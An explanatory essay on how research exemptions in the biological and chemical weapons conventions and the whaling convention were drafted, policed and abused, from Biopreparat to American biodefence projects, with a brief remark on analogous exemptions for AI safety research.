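# Research exemptions in weapons and conservation treaties: how they were policed, how they were abused, and what they imply for AI safety research

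## What is a research exemption, and why do bans contain one?

A research exemption is a treaty clause that lets states carry out an otherwise banned activity for research, protection or another approved purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but lets states grow dangerous microbes to develop vaccines. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans nerve gas but lets its members make small amounts for purposes such as testing gas masks. Governments adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982 under the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, but any member may still license its nationals to kill whales for science.

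Research exemptions are hard to write because the forbidden act and the permitted one can be physically the same. Culturing anthrax for a vaccine trial involves much of the same work as culturing it for a weapon. A chemist can make nerve agent to calibrate a detector or to fill a shell, and a whaler can kill a whale for research or for meat. A law against arson can describe the act and forbid it, but a ban with a research exemption has to separate permitted cases from forbidden ones by something other than the act itself.

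The Geneva Protocol of 1925 needed no research exemption because it prohibited only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, not their development or production. As the lawyer Barry de Vries explains in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), states attached reservations that reduced the protocol to a promise not to use these weapons first, and they could lawfully go on developing biological weapons. The later treaties also banned development, production and possession. These bans covered laboratory work, so without an exemption they would have outlawed much of the work on defences along with the weapons.

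### The three treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators had tried for years, without success, to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. Tuzmukhamedov's introductory note for the United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, traces the breakthrough to 1971, when they agreed to take biological weapons first and the Soviet and American delegations introduced separate but identical drafts. The General Assembly adopted the text on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page of the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), 189 states have joined.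 No inspectorate oversees them. They hold a review conference every five years, and since the 1986 conference they have agreed to exchange confidence-building measures, which are uninspected declarations about laboratories and defence programmes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in the 1990s. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and obliges each State Party to destroy its existing weapons and weapons plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a standing body in The Hague, carries out inspections under the treaty and has 193 member states, according to the Russian news agency TASS in *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The biological convention has far less machinery behind it. Tuzmukhamedov notes that its entire text is barely half as long as the one article of the chemical convention that sets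 up the OPCW.

The whaling convention is older, and it began as a set of hunting rules. Governments adopted it on 2 December 1946, after agreements in 1931 and 1937 had failed to bring whaling under control. Its catch rules are in an annex, the Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend, and an amendment binds every member that does not object to it. The 1982 moratorium was an amendment that set the catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. The research exemption is 45 years older than that ban. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a judgment of the United Nations court that decides disputes between states, records that the 1937 agreement already let governments issue special permits, which are national licences to kill whales for scientific research. The drafters of the exemption wrote it as an exception to rules such as closed seasons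 and closed areas, and it remained in place after the commercial limit became zero.

### Why negotiators granted the exemptions

The ban on biological weapons exempts some research because states that gave up the weapons still had to treat infections and protect themselves against any enemy that kept them. The convention permits work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview for the International Committee of the Red Cross, the negotiators took "prophylactic" to cover diagnosis, therapy and immunization, and "protective" to cover masks, clothing, air and water filters, and detection. The overview adds that testing may continue in laboratories "and even in the field". Protective work matters all the more because states that have renounced retaliation in kind have little left but defence. The parties undertake "never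 in any circumstances" to acquire the weapons, a phrase that Tuzmukhamedov reads as giving up reciprocity.

The exemptions in the chemical weapons ban also protect an industry. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Chlorine, which is used to disinfect drinking water, fits that definition. A ban without exemptions would have closed much of the world's chemical production, and the preamble records the parties' wish to promote free trade in chemicals for permitted purposes. The convention therefore allows industrial, agricultural, research, medical and protective uses of toxic chemicals in general. For Schedule 1 chemicals, the warfare agents and close precursors on its most restricted list, it allows only research, medical, pharmaceutical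 and protective uses. One Schedule 1 chemical is saxitoxin, a natural poison found in some shellfish, and the parties later relaxed the notice rules for sending a few milligrams of it abroad for medical diagnosis.

The case for killing whales for research is that, to set catch limits, the whaling commission needs to know how many there are, how old they are and how fast they breed. The guidelines it used for reviewing permits referred to "information essential for rational management of the stock". But the exemption is wider than that. The International Court of Justice found in 2014 that a research programme may pursue aims other than conservation or sustainable hunting, so long as it fosters scientific knowledge.

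These justifications differ in strength. Nobody can check a nerve-agent detector without some nerve agent. Whale biologists can often avoid killing whales, since biopsy darts, satellite tags and sighting surveys all yield data from living animals. The court accepted that lethal sampling, or killing animals for research data, was the only feasible way to get some of the data Japan's researchers sought. It also recorded expert evidence that the alternatives had advanced considerably in twenty years. An exemption written when killing was the obvious method can therefore become less justified as other methods improve.

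### Four ways to draw the line

Treaty drafters have used four devices to separate permitted activities from forbidden ones: a purpose test, a quantity cap, a limit on sites, and a permit with outside review.

A purpose test makes an activity lawful or unlawful by what it is for. Arms-control lawyers call it the general purpose criterion, and the biological convention depends on it almost entirely. The treaty outlaws any agent or toxin of a type, or in a quantity, that has no peaceful justification, rather than listing forbidden germs. De Vries, writing for the Lieber Institute, points out that this wording is neutral about technology, so it covers agents that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. Purpose is harder to inspect than equipment. An inspector can see and measure a fermenter, but the reason for owning it is in plans, budgets and people's heads, so type and quantity serve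 as evidence of that reason. For example, a laboratory that claims to make vaccine for a few thousand soldiers, but keeps enough bacteria to infect a country, will have difficulty justifying the surplus.

A quantity cap replaces part of the argument about motive with a number. Under the chemical convention, a State Party may not hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year, and much smaller ceilings apply to particular kinds of laboratory. Inspectors can settle most disputes about these limits by weighing stocks and checking records. The purpose test still applies below the limit, so making even a kilogram of nerve agent for use as a weapon breaks the treaty. The cap limits the harm a state can do by lying about its reasons.

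A cap on quantity works better for nerve agent than for bacteria, because bacteria multiply and a culture that fits in a freezer can seed a production run. A weight limit would therefore probably have done much less for the biological convention, which mentions quantities but specifies none. The whaling convention also sets no fixed number for research catches. The government that issues the permit sets whatever limit it "thinks fit".

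The chemical convention also restricts where the work may happen. Apart from small approved exceptions, a state may make Schedule 1 chemicals only at a single small-scale facility, which is declared and inspected. It must give the OPCW the location, an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams, and for a new plant it must do this at least 180 days before operations begin. Large-scale production that inspectors find anywhere else is unlawful whatever its purpose. A site limit works only where few people have a good reason to do the dangerous work, but hospitals, universities and vaccine firms in every country handle pathogens. De Vries warns that newer tools, including automated laboratories that researchers run remotely, are spreading biological capability further beyond state-run and specialised facilities.

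The whaling convention uses a permit with outside review. A government that wants to allow research whaling issues a special permit and reports it to the commission. The commission has had a Scientific Committee since 1950, and the Schedule provides for that committee to review and comment on permits before governments issue them. The government makes the final decision, so the committee cannot block a permit the way a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market. Under the chemical convention, the state also approves its own single small-scale facility, but an international inspectorate then visits the plant.

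### Who decides whether the purpose is genuine

Each device leaves some room for judgment, so what matters most is whether the state that benefits from the exemption exercises that judgment or someone else does. Under the biological convention, each state judges its own work. Another party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. This arrangement also fails honest states. When Russia accused Ukrainian laboratories of research on biological weapons, an accusation that de Vries calls false, no independent body had the job of inspecting them, so no one could clear a laboratory that had done nothing wrong.

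Under the whaling convention, the government that grants a permit is the first to decide what counts as research. It may have an interest in the answer, because the convention lets permit holders sell the meat. In the Antarctic case, the International Court of Justice held that whether killing whales is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Most disputes about research exemptions never reach a court. The court could rule on this one only because Australia and Japan had both accepted its jurisdiction through general declarations, and Japan still argued that the dispute fell outside them.

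An outside judge helps with one kind of abuse but does little about concealment, in which a state hides a forbidden programme in a secret plant or behind the front of a lawful laboratory. The law is usually clear in such cases, but other states lack the facts. If they could prove that a vaccine institute was filling bombs, they would not need a ruling on the meaning of "protective". The remedies are therefore ways of getting those facts, such as inspections, declarations that outsiders can check against other records, intelligence work and protection for insiders who talk.

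A state can also stretch an exemption openly, by announcing what it is doing and insisting that the clause covers it. In March 2005, Japan submitted the plan for the second phase of its Antarctic programme to the Scientific Committee, with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Inspectors aboard the ships would have found nothing that the plan had not already disclosed, because the dispute was over whether a programme of that size was research. Stopping this kind of abuse takes someone with the authority to interpret the clause and enforce that interpretation, or wording that leaves less to interpret.

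The two abuses can overlap. A government may declare a laboratory and describe its equipment accurately but lie about its purpose, and other states then need both the facts and someone with the authority to rule on them. Drafters should still ask which abuse a research exemption invites, because they can spend years negotiating inspections for a clause whose weakness is that nobody has the power to reject a claim that work is research.

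People who write rules for AI now face the same problem, since some proposed bans on AI systems improving AI would exempt safety research. An experiment that makes a system safer may look much like one that makes it more capable, and a developer could disguise forbidden work as safety research or openly claim that the exemption covers more than it does.

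## What does the Biological Weapons Convention allow as protective work, and who checks?

Article I of the convention contains both the ban and the research exemption in a single sentence. Each State Party undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or another peaceful purpose. No separate clause lists the research that states may do. Agents and toxins are banned unless they have a peaceful justification, so any argument about how far the exemption reaches is also an argument about what the treaty forbids.

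### The wording of Article I

"Types" and "quantities" are the only physical facts in the test. Type matters most for agents with few peaceful uses. Breeding a plague strain to resist every antibiotic used in hospitals is harder to justify than keeping the ordinary strain. Quantity is a useful clue in a research laboratory, where a few millilitres are usually enough, but a poor one in a vaccine factory, which may have good reason to grow thousands of litres of a pathogen. Read literally, the word "and" would limit the ban to agents unjustified in both type and quantity, so a state could hold any amount of a germ that has some medical use. The better reading is that an agent is banned if either its type or its quantity is unjustified, because otherwise the reference to quantity would have almost no effect.

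Wissinger (2015) points out in *The BWC Gray Area* that the treaty does not define its permitted purposes. The negotiators understood "protective" to mean such things as masks, filters and detectors, but this is not in the text. The article's opening words, "never in any circumstances", do rule out keeping germs to deter an enemy, since deterrence depends on a threat to use them. The broadest permitted category, "other peaceful purposes", includes brewing, farming and basic science with no connection to defence.

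The article's second paragraph bans munitions, devices and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", with no exception for protective work. A state may therefore grow anthrax to test an air filter, but the text does not expressly permit it to build a germ bomb for the same test. Critics later challenged a secret American project on this point.

Article I sets no limit on quantities, names no sites and requires no advance approval. A defence ministry can open a laboratory and start work on plague without first notifying another government. The parties can agree on interpretations at their review conferences, and they have done so on one important gap, the use of biological weapons, which Article I does not mention. De Vries notes in his article for the Lieber Institute that later conferences declared that the ban covers use as well. The parties have not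 reached a similar agreement on what counts as protective.

### How research dropped out of the text

The convention's bans begin with development and do not cover research. The first proposal, Britain's 1969 draft, would also have banned research aimed at producing the prohibited agents. *The UK and Why 'Research' Was Dropped* (Walker, 2012) traces the change from the British side.

By the time serious negotiations began, the United States had renounced biological weapons, in November 1969, and toxins, in February 1970. According to the ICRC overview, it said that its military programmes would be confined to research and development for defensive purposes. A ban on research "aimed at" weapons would have left that work lawful on paper. But other governments would have had to judge the aim of each experiment, and a study of how long anthrax spores survive in air is as useful to a bomb designer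 as to a filter designer. That difficulty is a plausible reason for leaving research out of the ban, and it made the omission convenient for any state that wanted to keep a defence programme.

The final text comes more from a Soviet draft than from the British one. The minister Joseph Godber told the House of Commons in November 1971 that it came directly from a Soviet redraft of that March (Hansard, 1971). American diplomatic papers list the Soviet text, submitted on behalf of nine states, as *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). The convention's formal name still includes the three activities in that title.

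The protective exemption took its present form between the last two versions of the treaty. CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology* reproduces Article I from the matching American and Soviet drafts of 5 August 1971. That version, like the final one, did not mention research, and it permitted agents for "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes", with no mention of protection. The final text, which twelve delegations submitted on 28 September, added "protective". It also added "never in any circumstances" and the phrase "whatever their origin or method of production", which extends the ban to toxins made by chemical synthesis. Adding "protective" may have changed little in law, since a gas mask arguably serves a peaceful purpose anyway, but it gave military laboratories an explicit basis for their work.

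British diplomats linked the exemption for protective work to the question of whether states could still use germ weapons. In August 1971 their ambassador, Henry Hainworth, warned that the draft left in place the reservations to the Geneva Protocol by which states had kept a right to retaliate with germs. He said this might make other parties suspicious of "what would otherwise be quite innocent activities". His concern was reasonable, because a large store of plague vaccine for soldiers looks more like preparation for an attack if its owner may still retaliate than if it has given up germ warfare entirely. Godber said that the final draft went "a considerable way" to meet British wishes on use.

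The convention's ban does not mention research, but it still restricts laboratory work, which needs microbes. Acquiring or retaining them without a peaceful justification is banned whether the owner calls the work research or production. The ban does not cover studies done on paper or by computer, or experiments on cultures that a laboratory holds for a legitimate reason. In 1972 this gap was fairly small, because making a weapon required finding and growing a physical agent. Giordano (2025) argues in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* that the gap has since widened, because a weapon may now begin as a workflow of data, design tools and synthetic DNA. He writes that states could use Article I to condemn the finished product, but that it does not address the earlier steps.

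### Would any justification do?

Critics of the clause point to the word "no". If the treaty bans only agents that have no justification, even a minor peaceful use might make a stock lawful. A state with kilograms of botulinum toxin, which is both a poison and a medicine, could cite the medical use or the need to test detectors as a justification. Article I does not require the peaceful use to be the main one, or the amount to be the minimum needed for it. Wissinger adds that there is no objective test for the holder's intention.

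The reply relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The preamble of the biological convention states the parties' aim "to exclude completely the possibility" that anyone will use germs or toxins as weapons. A reading that let a token vaccine project legalise an arsenal would defeat that aim. Article I also requires the justification to cover both the type and the quantity of the agent or toxin. A state that needs one gram to calibrate a detector can justify one gram on that basis, but it would need a separate reason to hold kilograms.

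The reply is the better legal argument, but it has limited practical force. A judge can apply a standard of good faith, but the convention gives no court jurisdiction over disputes about its meaning. Two governments can therefore disagree for decades about whether the convention allows the same stockpile.

Within a country, courts can decide whether work is protective. Article IV obliges each party to enforce the prohibition at home, and the American implementing law, section 175 of Title 18 of the United States Code, is stricter than the treaty in several ways. It criminalises possession of an agent "of a type or in a quantity" that is not "reasonably justified" under the circumstances by a "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose". Because the statute says "or" where the treaty says "and", an unjustified type or an unjustified quantity is enough, and "reasonably"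 rules out far-fetched excuses. The statute also mentions research, which the treaty does not, but protects it only if it is genuine. A jury can weigh the evidence, and a convicted possessor faces up to ten years in prison. But American prosecutors choose whom to charge, so the law cannot settle whether another government's programme is protective, and it is a weak check on Washington's own.

Some analysts would judge laboratories by signs an outsider can observe instead of searching for intent. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, propose scoring each laboratory from 1 (safest) to 4 on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, then averaging the scores to place it in a tier. A tier 4 rating could trigger an investigation without anyone having to accuse a state of making weapons. However, a weapons programme might be well run. A laboratory with excellent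 safety procedures and senior oversight that refused all visitors could score 1 on the first three indicators and 4 on transparency. Its average of 1.75 would be close to the tier for work that is probably peaceful, and a poorly funded but honest public health laboratory could score worse. The proposal would probably work better if a very bad transparency score were enough to prompt a visit whatever the average.

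### Consultation and complaint

A government that suspects another of abusing the exemption has two routes under the treaty. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, either directly or through United Nations procedures. The parties later agreed that any of them could request a formal consultative meeting, where the accuser presents its case and the accused responds.

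Cuba was the first to use that procedure. In 1996, as Bijl and colleagues recount, it accused the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, an insect that attacks crops, from an aircraft. The parties met in Geneva the following year but could not reach a definite conclusion. They disagreed even about whether the convention applied, since Denmark and the Netherlands thought it did not cover insects. The consultation let Cuba present its complaint and the United States reply, but nobody at the meeting had the power to gather evidence independently.

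Article VI allows a party to complain to the Security Council, which may investigate, and the parties promise to cooperate if it does. A permanent member can veto an investigation. Another problem is that the complaint should include all possible evidence of the breach, but the evidence that would settle a dispute over purpose is usually inside the laboratory the complainant wants inspected. Satellite photographs can show a fermentation building, but not whether it is making vaccine. In 2022 Russia used both Article VI and the consultation procedure in Article V over laboratories in Ukraine, without obtaining an investigation.

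Britain's draft had instead included a complaints procedure through the United Nations Secretary-General, according to Hansard, but only for the use of biological weapons. Since the 1980s the Secretary-General has had a separate power to investigate alleged use without a Security Council vote. That power does not extend to a laboratory where someone may be preparing a weapon, which is where a false claim of protective work would do harm.

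### The yearly declarations

To reduce suspicion, the parties agreed in 1986 to share information through confidence-building measures, which they expanded in 1991. The additions included a declaration of past offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 and, most relevant to the exemption, a form for declaring national biological defence research.

The defence form requires a state to say whether it has a defence programme and to describe the programme's aims, funding and main areas of work, such as vaccines, detection, decontamination and the behaviour of germs in air. For each important facility, the state gives the location, the laboratory area at each level of containment, the number and kind of staff, the source of funds and the policy on publishing results. It also outlines the microbes and toxins under study and any outdoor aerosol experiments. Readers can compare these declarations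 with scientific papers, budgets and satellite images. If a country reports forty staff but its budget documents show money for four hundred, other governments can raise the discrepancy under Article V.

No inspector checks the answers, and each government decides for itself which projects belong on the form. The obligation is political, not part of the treaty text, so a state that sends nothing has broken a promise made at a conference without clearly breaching the convention. Many parties send nothing in a given year, and Giordano notes that the measures vary in quality as well as participation. The Soviet Union filed returns in the late 1980s while it ran a large secret weapons programme. The forms are most useful for reassuring governments about states that are already inclined to be open.

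Giordano suggests strengthening the returns, adding voluntary visits by experts from other countries, and creating a standing group to assess disputed laboratories. He calls these measures "verification-adjacent", meaning that they would increase confidence in compliance without proving it. States could refuse visits, just as they can decline to submit returns, though a refusal would at least be informative if visits became normal.

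### Why the inspection protocol failed in 2001

France had objected to the lack of inspection from the beginning. Its representative told the General Assembly's First Committee in November 1971 that the treaty could be the first step towards "disarmament without control", and that countries without satellites and spies would have no way to check on the others. France passed a national ban in 1972 but stayed out of the convention until 1984.

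Governments began a serious attempt to fix this in the early 1990s. A group of experts called VEREX studied ways to verify compliance, and the Ad Hoc Group then spent years negotiating a legally binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have created an international organisation, required declarations from defence programmes and certain other laboratories, and allowed visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. It would have applied parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification system to biology.

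The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter states that wanted the weapons. He also argued that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States was unwilling to reopen the text, and at the review conference that winter it proposed ending the group's mandate. The delegates then suspended the meeting for a year.

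The United States objected partly because biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical ones. Inspectors can count a chemical stockpile, but a small culture can be poured down a drain and regrown from a vial within days, and the equipment left behind has ordinary uses. The United States argued that inspections would create false confidence in cheats while exposing honest companies and defence laboratories to industrial spying. Supporters of the protocol never claimed that a visit would always find a weapon. They expected visits to make cheating harder to organise, because a cover story would have to hold up when inspectors questioned staff and compared records with equipment. They also expected visits to give wrongly accused states a way to clear themselves.

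Both sides had a point, but they judged the protocol by different standards. If inspections had to prove that a laboratory's purpose was peaceful, the protocol would probably have failed. It is more useful to compare it with the alternative, which turned out to be two decades of unverified declarations. A protocol that only forced governments to explain their defence programmes to outsiders in person would have improved on that. The secrecy objection was harder to answer, since a defence laboratory may have good reason to hide which vaccines do not work.

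### The working group since 2022

The parties returned to verification at the 2022 review conference. The previous year the United States had itself proposed a group to consider measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", as CBW Events reported during the conference. The parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention to cover seven subjects, including compliance and verification, confidence-building measures, and advice on science and technology. The group must report to the next review conference, in 2027, and decides by consensus, so any delegation can block the result.

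By the end of August 2026 the working group had spent about 55 working days on substance and had five left. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, put the share of the draft report that delegates had accepted, formally or informally, at 93.5 per cent. That figure overstates how close they were to agreement, because each agreed paragraph is provisional until the whole report passes and the remaining text concerned some of the oldest disputes, including sanctions and whether the group's new bodies must also work by consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also described export restrictions on biological materials as deeply contested. On the first day of the August session, several delegations declined to confirm publicly the wording they had accepted in private.

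The most developed proposals would create two permanent mechanisms, one to promote cooperation on peaceful biology and one to review scientific developments and report to the parties every year. The review mechanism could indirectly help with the protective-purposes clause by giving governments a common technical view of what a new method can do. In August, delegates also agreed the section on confidence-building measures, after Russia had pressed for attention to its proposal that states declare military laboratories abroad.

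The delegates had agreed on most of a compromise list of verification topics for a further open-ended working group to discuss. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the facilitator presented the topics as following the categories in Article I: activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. This would bring the talks back to questions that the 1971 text left open, such as how much of an agent a defence laboratory needs. But the list is an agenda and would not give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory. The American delegation raised questions about the words "legally binding", and the delegates had not settled whether the later talks could lead to binding rules.

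De Vries thought in February 2026 that recommendations were unlikely in time for the 2027 conference, mainly because of Russian obstruction. Guthrie identified Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, but he also reported American reservations on several points. He observed that final compromises tend to come only when time is short. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he remained optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

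The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, has asked delegates to find ways for the 2027 conference to put decisions into effect immediately, because measures that need more preparation might have to wait for the following review conference, in 2032.

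## How did states hide behind or stretch the protective-purposes clause?

The largest known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention began at about the time the Soviet Union signed it. The convention required the government to close the Ministry of Defence's existing germ weapons programme, but in the early 1970s the leadership added a second branch, staffed largely by civilian scientists.

### Biopreparat

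The new branch worked through Biopreparat, officially a civilian enterprise that developed vaccines and other medicines. It did make some medical products, so it had a good reason to employ microbiologists, buy fermenters and keep dangerous cultures. The military paid for the secret work and set its goals. At its height the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

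Article I made this cover more useful, because the presence of plague bacteria in a Soviet institute was not incriminating by itself. The Soviet Union also had a real need to control plague and anthrax, which occurred naturally on its territory. An outsider could not tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory without knowing how much it could produce and who had ordered the work.

### The Sverdlovsk deaths

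In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was plausible because people can catch anthrax from livestock. American officials suspected an accident at a military microbiology compound in the city, and in March 1980 they asked Moscow to explain. Article V provides for direct consultation of this kind, but it gave the Americans no way to test the answer. The Soviet government kept to its story, and in 1988 sent doctors to the United States to present it to American scientists.

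Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which contradicted the story by indicating that the victims had inhaled anthrax. In 1992 and 1993 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat explanation plausible, interviewed survivors and families and mapped where the victims had been. The team's 1994 article in *Science* showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military compound.

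Proof of an anthrax leak in 1979 would not have established a breach of the treaty, because a defence laboratory may lawfully keep anthrax. Moscow could have admitted to an accident during vaccine research. Its accusers would then have had to show that the compound held more than any defensive project could justify, which required access to the site or a witness from inside.

### Defectors and the 1992 admission

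American officials publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty before they had a witness. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that the United States had reported the violation to Congress every year since 1984. These reports changed little, because Moscow denied them and other governments could not check the intelligence behind them.

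In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. As an insider, he could describe the organisation and its purpose. Britain and the United States took his account to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts evaded questions and insisted that the work was defensive.

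Soviet experts made return visits to American sites that December. One of the experts was Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He later wrote that he had found no sign of an American weapons programme, although his superiors wanted evidence of one. Specialists have questioned some of his more dramatic claims about Soviet weapons, but his account of Biopreparat's organisation and offensive purpose agrees with Pasechnik's.

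President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it closed that April. In May he attributed the Sverdlovsk deaths to military work. He had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the outbreak.

*Governing dual-use technologies*, a study by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) of lessons from arms control for AI agreements, concludes that defectors exposed the Soviet programme, which the convention had failed to detect. This is broadly right, though American intelligence had suspected a violation for years. The defectors gave first-hand testimony about the programme's purpose, which satellites could not provide. No government filed a complaint under Article VI, under which the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation, or called a formal consultative meeting. The yearly declarations did not reveal the programme.

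### The visits to Russian sites

In September 1992 officials from Russia, Britain and the United States met in Moscow to settle what remained of the programme. In their joint statement, archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its testing site, halved the number of people in military biological programmes and cut research funding by 30 per cent. It also promised an inquiry, with foreign experts, into the St Petersburg institute that Pasechnik had directed.

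These reductions were hard to assess because outsiders can learn little from a halved workforce unless they know its original size and what the remaining staff do. The statement therefore set up working groups. One of their tasks was to look for equipment or "excess capacity inconsistent with their stated purpose" at sites in all three countries, which was a practical way to apply the purpose test to equipment.

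Visits to civilian sites could begin at once, but the three governments' working groups still had to settle terms for military ones. According to the American announcement, also kept by FAS, they would consider "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping" on a reciprocal basis. The military sites mattered most, since the Ministry of Defence had run the original programme and Biopreparat had worked for it.

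British ministers gave Parliament inconsistent accounts of the visits. Hansard (1994) lists five non-military sites and visits in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994. Hansard (1999) lists four facilities and visits in October 1993 and January 1994. The later answer may have left out the November 1992 visit because it belonged to the St Petersburg inquiry. The last visit in both accounts was in January 1994, so by April 1999 Western experts had made no visit under the agreement for more than five years.

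The main obstacle was disagreement over reciprocal inspections. When the agreement was announced, an American official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Russia had to deal with "a 20-year Soviet violation", while the United States had complied in full. On that view, equal inspections made little sense, but Russian officials wanted comparable access to Western sites. Russian teams visited American and British sites in early 1994, including plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. In November 1994 a defence minister said that discussions were continuing (Hansard, 1994), but the governments never agreed terms for military laboratories. The process lapsed in the mid-1990s without a finding on whether the programme had ended.

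### South Africa's Project Coast

South Africa joined the convention in 1975, and in the early 1980s its military began a secret chemical and biological programme called Project Coast. Officials said it was meant to protect troops in Angola, who they feared might face chemical weapons. Some of the work was defensive, such as research on protective clothing. But the project also ran front companies that posed as private laboratories, and scientists from one of them later told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that they had prepared poisons for use against opponents of apartheid.

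Such a programme could escape the quantity test in Article I, since poisoning takes very little material and a small research stock looks normal. The public learned most of the story after police arrested the project's head, the military doctor Wouter Basson, on a drugs charge in 1997 and found trunks of its documents. The commission held hearings the following year. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002, so the strongest public evidence about the programme is the documents and testimony rather than a criminal verdict. Britain and the United States had privately pressed the government about the programme in 1994, but no treaty body investigated.

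### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

The Soviet and South African governments hid work that few lawyers would have defended. The American dispute of 2001 was mainly about what the exemption meant, because officials defended the disputed projects once they became public. Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described three of these projects in the *New York Times* on 4 September 2001.

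In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb, without live agent, to learn how the original would perform. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small production plant in Nevada from equipment sold on the open market and ran it with harmless microbes to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. Jefferson was a plan to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described and test whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

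The Bush administration said government lawyers had reviewed the projects and found them lawful. It relied first on the purpose test, arguing that a country cannot design good defences without knowing what an attacker could do, and that intelligence reports may not show this. By this reasoning, an experiment done only to measure a threat is protective, even when it reproduces part of what an enemy would do. Officials also said Clear Vision's device lacked parts a working weapon would need.

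Critics replied that this argument has no natural stopping point. A state could build a complete weapon, test it and improve it, and describe each step as an assessment of what an enemy might achieve. It would then have the knowledge that a development programme produces, and would differ from a violator only in its intentions. A later government with different intentions would inherit that knowledge.

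Critics had a stronger textual argument against Clear Vision, because the protective exemption does not extend to Article I's ban on devices "designed" for hostile use. The dispute was over whether "designed" refers to the builder's purpose, which would make a copy built for testing lawful, or to what the device is built to do, which would ban a faithful copy of a germ bomb whatever the builder intends. The second reading is more persuasive, because the first would let a state excuse any device by stating a motive, and so restore the missing exemption.

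The other two projects were easier to defend. Jefferson tested an existing vaccine against a strain that another country had already made, which is close to the ordinary meaning of protection if the amount was small. Bacchus used harmless microbes, so the ban on agents hardly applied to it, but its value for defence was less direct because it helped intelligence agencies recognise hidden weapons plants and did not protect anyone from disease.

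The secrecy did more damage than any single experiment. The United States left these projects out of its yearly declarations. A short entry explaining their purpose would not have ended the argument over Clear Vision, but it would have made it harder to portray the work as concealed weapons development.

The report appeared six weeks after Washington had rejected the inspection protocol. Officials told the *New York Times* that Washington had rejected it in significant part to keep such projects secret, in addition to its public objections. Those objections may still have been sincere, but other governments could now see that the protocol's declarations and visits would have exposed work that Washington wanted to hide and that some governments would have called a violation.

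No party asked for a formal consultative meeting about the projects. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the report, and letters containing anthrax then killed five people.

### Biodefence laboratories after 2001

After the anthrax letters, the United States greatly expanded its defensive research, and the dispute over threat assessment moved to new laboratories. The most controversial was the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2004 an official's presentation listed growing, modifying, storing and dispersing pathogens among its threat assessment tasks. Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel objected in *Biodefense Crossing the Line* that other governments would see the same list as evidence of an offensive programme if it came from a rival. Leonard had been the chief American negotiator of the convention.

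The Department of Homeland Security answered that the work was defensive and that its own reviewers checked planned projects against the convention. Internal review can stop an overenthusiastic scientist, but it does much less to reassure foreign governments, because the reviewers work for the state whose purposes are in question.

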